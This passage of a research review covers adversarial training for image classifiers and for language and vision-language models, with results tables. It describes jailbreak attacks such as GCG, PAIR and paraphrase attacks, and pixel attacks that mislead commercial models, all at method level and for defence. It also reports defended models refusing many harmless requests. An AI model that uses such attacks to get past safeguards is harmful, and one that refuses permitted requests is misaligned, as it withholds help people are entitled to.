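| ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

A standard ConvNeXt or vision transformer has no convolutional stem and cuts the photograph into separate square patches in one step. On ConvNeXt-T, replacing this step with a convolutional stem raised accuracy under attack by about ten points in both norms not used in training, but by only one point in L∞. Singh and colleagues call the reason an open question. Scale also helped, but ViT-g still misclassifies more than half of the photographs under L1 attacks.

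Kannan and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that real attackers would probably use changes that norms describe poorly. Zimmerli and colleagues tested one such change by covering photographs with visible, partly transparent geometric patterns. Six people choosing among ten classes still recognised over 93% of the pictures at every pattern strength, while several networks did much worse even with faint patterns.

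They then trained ResNet-50 networks for three epochs on photographs, half of which carried such patterns. The networks learned to handle new shapes but not new colours. None of these networks had PGD training, so the experiment doesn't measure how well robust ImageNet models handle visible patterns. But as in the tests with different norms, training protected mainly against changes similar to those it included.

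### Robust networks and human categories

A network can give the same answer when any photograph is changed slightly and still classify less familiar images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using images designed to make two robust networks disagree. They used four networks trained with three-step PGD at 4/255: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L.

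For each pair of networks, the researchers picked two of eight classes, such as lion and garbage truck. A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one network strongly favoured the first class and the other network the second. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. It produced 1,008 images with object-like shapes. For each image, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two classes.

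Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made with it, which is about chance. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

The coin-toss result is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one matches the person's answer each time, and their average agreement with people has to be 50%. An individual network could still have matched people most of the time, but none of the four did.

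Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any network was 73.2%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often, though a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest relationship.

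These results are consistent with the networks' robust accuracy. Adversarial training holds the network's answer constant only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated images lie outside those regions. Reznik and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly determine where the boundaries between classes run there.

### Input size, classes, data or compute?

The most useful evidence on what makes ImageNet harder comes from Singh and colleagues. They took their ConvNeXt-B, which was already robust on ImageNet to perturbations of up to 8/255, and trained it further on three other datasets with the same perturbation limit.

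| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 93.6% | 58.2% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 74.8% | 34.2% | 46% |
| Flowers-102 | 224 × 224 | 102 | 84.0% | 54.8% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 71.7% | 33.2% | 46% |

On small images, the network scored 24 points lower with a hundred classes than with ten. It scored 21 points higher on large images than on small ones when both datasets had about a hundred classes. It did almost equally well on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, although ImageNet has 49 times as many input values and ten times as many classes. If input size were the main obstacle, the network should have scored much lower on the two datasets with large images.

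The comparison somewhat favours large images, because the network was first trained on full-size photographs. Flowers may also be easier to tell apart than the classes of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so the 24-point difference is not due only to having more classes.

Results differ for small networks trained with little compute. *SORA* reports 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a small ResNet on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Pan's one-step method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes but much smaller images. The methods and photographs differ, but larger images may well be harder for a network with little capacity and no earlier training.

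Singh and colleagues also tested the same trained network on photographs of different sizes. Enlarging the input from 224 to 256 pixels a side raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though the attacker could change 31% more values. At 8/255, accuracy rose slightly at 256 pixels but fell to 27.9% at 320, where the extra detail no longer made up for the extra values open to attack. This fits the earlier experiments on resolution, in which much of the loss of robustness on larger images was avoidable.

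Data and training length both matter. For ViT-H, adding DataComp-1B and processing 20 times as many images in the first stage raised robust accuracy by 13.3 points, while going from ViT-B to ViT-H on ImageNet alone added 2.4. The 13.3-point gain combines the effects of changing the data and training for longer. When Wang and colleagues used more varied images but processed the same number, ViT-L gained 1.4 points.

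A shortage of computation can't explain why ImageNet at 4/255 is still no easier than CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wang and colleagues estimate that training ViT-g took 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, but their figures match a count that includes only forward passes and treats a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. A full count comes to a few times 10²¹, which is about the same as or somewhat more than the CIFAR-10 record took.

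The number of classes and the amount of training therefore probably explain more of the gap than input size does, but no experiment has separated these factors cleanly. To do so, researchers could take 10, 100 or all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same number of photographs per class, and shrink the photographs to several sizes. They could then train one network design on every combination, with equal computation and at both 4/255 and 8/255. A much easier first step would be to test the best CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255, which would at least remove the difference in perturbation budget from the comparison.

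## Does adversarial training carry over to language and multimodal models?

Adversarial training makes language models harder to manipulate, but it protects best against attacks like those used in training and often makes the models refuse harmless requests. For models that also take images, researchers have trained image encoders that resist small pixel changes. Such changes still mislead widely used commercial systems.

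### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why jailbreaks are a harder problem to define and solve than adversarial images.

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51 for example, but text is made of discrete tokens. They therefore can't follow the gradient in small steps and arrive at real text. Automated attacks on text are slow, and people still find some of the strongest text attacks by hand, whereas on images gradient attacks usually do better than people.

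No norm measures whether two texts mean the same thing, either. Deleting "not" from a sentence changes one word but reverses the meaning, while two paraphrases may share almost no words. A perturbation budget is also less useful here. Image attacks need one because an attacker could otherwise replace a cat with a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything.

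The output is open-ended too, so each answer has to be judged harmful or harmless. Researchers mostly use another language model for this, and it makes mistakes. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, so a fair test also has to include harmless requests.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the more hopeful view that preventing one kind of output in every context is simpler than labelling every image correctly. They reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms.

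### Training on text attacks

The most direct adaptation trains the model on attack prompts written in ordinary tokens. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, introduced one such method, R2D2. It generates attacks with GCG, an automated search that takes about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with seven billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and, before each weight update, runs five more search steps on a few of them instead of starting new searches. The update makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and ordinary conversations in the training data help keep the model useful.

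The GCG attack succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size with ordinary safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG. The trained model scored 6.0 on a conversation test, compared with 6.5 for a comparable model, a seemingly modest loss.

A different test showed a much larger loss of helpfulness. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave the model 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful ones in its training data, and it answered only 42.5% of them. It would refuse "Tell me a story" but comply when asked politely, so it had partly learned to react to a sentence's form instead of its content.

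### Changing the embeddings instead

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so an attack like PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues use this in continuous adversarial training (CAT), which looks for

minimise over θ: E [ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] − E′ [ log p(y′ | x′) ]

- x is a harmful request, written as embeddings, y is a refusal and ŷ is a harmful answer.
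- p is the probability that the model gives to an answer.
- δ shifts the embedding of each token by an L2 distance of at most ε. Ten gradient steps choose it to make ŷ as likely as possible.
- E averages over harmful requests, and E′ over ordinary requests x′ with good answers y′.

For Mistral-7B, ε was 5% of the average size of a token's embedding. The attack only makes the harmful answer more likely, while the training also rewards refusal and ordinary helpfulness. This differs from the original min-max objective, in which the attack maximizes the same loss that training minimizes.

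The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 100%. In early experiments, when this term became very low, models stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers added a cut-off. A second version, CAPO, doesn't need ordinary conversations for training, because its loss discourages large departures from the original model's probabilities.

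Changing embeddings takes far less computation than searching for text. The table uses the researchers' own count of passes through the model.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to make one adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes for the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

By this count, R2D2 takes about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. The true ratios may be several times smaller, because the count assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, while *HarmBench* describes 500. The difference in GPU time is smaller still, at roughly tenfold. *MixAT* (2025) lists 16 hours on eight A100 chips for R2D2 and under seven hours on two for CAT.

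The training helped against text attacks, but unevenly. It was not obvious beforehand that it would help, since the altered embeddings generally match no real text. The table shows how often three automated attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests, and how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
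| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

CAT did little or nothing against PAIR on these two models. CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-Mini, but on Gemma, another small model, GCG still succeeded on 17.5% of requests and PAIR on 12.5%.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why the protection transfers to text. It proves a bound on a simplified transformer's error under text attacks, and this bound falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings.

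### Changing the activations

Latent adversarial training applies the changes deeper in the network, to the activations, the numbers passed between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove a harmful ability more thoroughly. They used PGD with an L2 budget at four evenly spaced layers to push the model toward a particular harmful answer, and also changed the embeddings.

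Before any extra training, the most successful of six attacks on Llama-3-8B worked 48.8% of the time. Training the model to refuse harmful requests without an attack cut the highest success rate to 14.3%, and adding the two kinds of adversarial change cut it to 6.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The automatic judge may have counted many failed attacks as successes, so the true rates could be lower. But the researchers found prompts by hand that still worked.

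On Llama 2, latent adversarial training took over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Researchers also used it to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, and to make models forget specific knowledge so that later training had a harder time restoring it.

### Mixing attacks

A defence can look strong against each attack separately and still fail often, because different attacks succeed on different requests. *MixAT* therefore reports how many of 40 harmful requests got a harmful answer from at least one of seven approaches, including asking directly. Its training method rewrites about half of the harmful requests as persuasive paraphrases and then changes the embeddings, so that training also covers inputs close to real attack prompts. The table also gives the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that each model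 answered.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, any attack succeeds | Zephyr-7B, harmless answered | Llama-3-8B, any attack succeeds | Llama-3-8B, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 98.0% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | | |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent, retrained | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 15% | 74.0% | 25% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15% | 47.6% |

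Mixed training clearly makes models more robust than the older methods do. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because with only 40 requests, a measured rate of 15% is consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 29%. But the mixed-trained Llama-3-8B refused or failed to answer 60% of the harmless requests. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so a knowledge test alone would have missed most of the damage.

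The table shows weaker results for latent training than Sheshadri and colleagues reported. *MixAT* describes trouble tuning the method and a failure to reproduce the robustness of the released Llama-3-8B model, against which at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests.

Mixing helps because each method alone leaves the model more vulnerable to one type of attack. On Zephyr-7B, training only on paraphrases reduced the success rate of paraphrase attacks to 2.5% but left GCG's at 55%. CAT reduced GCG's success rate to 12.5% but left that of paraphrase attacks at 25%.

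Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the existing attacks and changed how training averages the losses. Their method, WARDEN, minimises

τ · log E [ exp(L/τ) ]

plus a term that helps to set τ during training. L is the loss on one attacked request. Suppose two requests have losses of 1 and 3. With τ = 1, the second request gets 88% of the weight in the next update, and with τ = 10 it gets 55%. The worst failures therefore count for more when τ is small.

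On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate with CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the rate with CAT from 6.3% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. Another version reduced the rate to 4.5% and kept the model about as useful as before. These rates are averages over four kinds of attack on 40 requests, so they are lower than *MixAT*'s stricter count would give.

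### Robust image encoders

Many vision-language models, such as LLaVA, pass each image through an encoder taken from CLIP and feed the result to a language model. Researchers can use PGD training to make the encoder robust without changing the language model.

*Robust CLIP* (2024) trains the encoder without labels to keep its features stable under attack and close to those of the original CLIP. In the paper's example at 4/255, LLaVA with this encoder resisted the attack and still described the picture well. With an earlier encoder trained using class labels, LLaVA also resisted, but its descriptions were worse, even for the unaltered picture. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also trains without labels, using ten-step PGD at 2/255 and 4/255.

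Both methods adjust an encoder that has already been trained. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that brief adversarial training on ImageNet after the main training greatly reduced CLIP's performance on unaltered images. The paper instead used adversarial images from the start of CLIP's training, which made LLaVA as well as CLIP more robust. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extended adversarial training to CLIP's text encoder while keeping the performance of the robust image encoder.

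This protection is narrow, as it is for classifiers. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural variations instead of computed pixel changes, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Deployed multimodal systems

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues reported in May 2026 that attack techniques known for about a decade still misled six commercial or openly released vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their larger tests, which tried to make models misidentify people or to evade content filters, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time. Newer models have been released since then.

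Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this problem, because the model's answer matches its mistaken reading of the image. The attacks worked less well on images with prominent text, some changes were visible to an attentive person, and a long answer could reveal that the model was describing something else.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks, but say it scales poorly, protects against only one threat model and reduces accuracy. The ImageNet results for ViT-g suggest that enough computation can partly overcome the scaling problem. Zhang and colleagues did not compare systems with and without a robust encoder, so their results don't show how much adversarial training would have helped. Most of their attacks used a budget of 8/255, twice the largest used to train the encoders in the two 2024 papers. They would prefer to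 add safeguards around the model, such as cryptographic proof of which camera took a picture, and to trust its answers less.

### Which lessons from images apply?

The best-supported lesson is that training needs fresh attacks made against the current model. *MixAT* reports that when all the attacks were made in advance on the original model, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests to Zephyr-7B, up from 12.5%, and on 52.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, up from 25%. (The paper's text gives the 12.5% figure, but its main table gives 15%.) The experiments also directly support the lessons that robustness is greatest against familiar attacks and can reduce ordinary usefulness.

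One-step training may be safer on language models than on images. On Gemma, one-step CAPO reduced GCG's success by 62.5 points, at least as much as the ten-step version did. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step version only with GCG. On images, one-step training fails against a many-step version of the attack used in training, and they report no such test.

The idea that larger models help is so far based mainly on analogy with image networks. *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within model families, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness across seven models. Neither study gave models of different sizes the same adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues did with image networks, so size could still help. The scaling laws for CIFAR-10 don't transfer, because their data,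 attack and measure of success are specific to images.

PGD training earned trust through years of public attacks, but that trust doesn't carry over to language-model defences either. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that outsiders broke more than 50 earlier defences, but that such tests will probably be rarer for language models because they take so much computation. Outside tests of finished products don't fill this gap, because they measure all of a model's safety training together and can't isolate what adversarial training contributed. One such test, reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that three Anthropic models resisted most attacks but still failed under sustained automated pressure.
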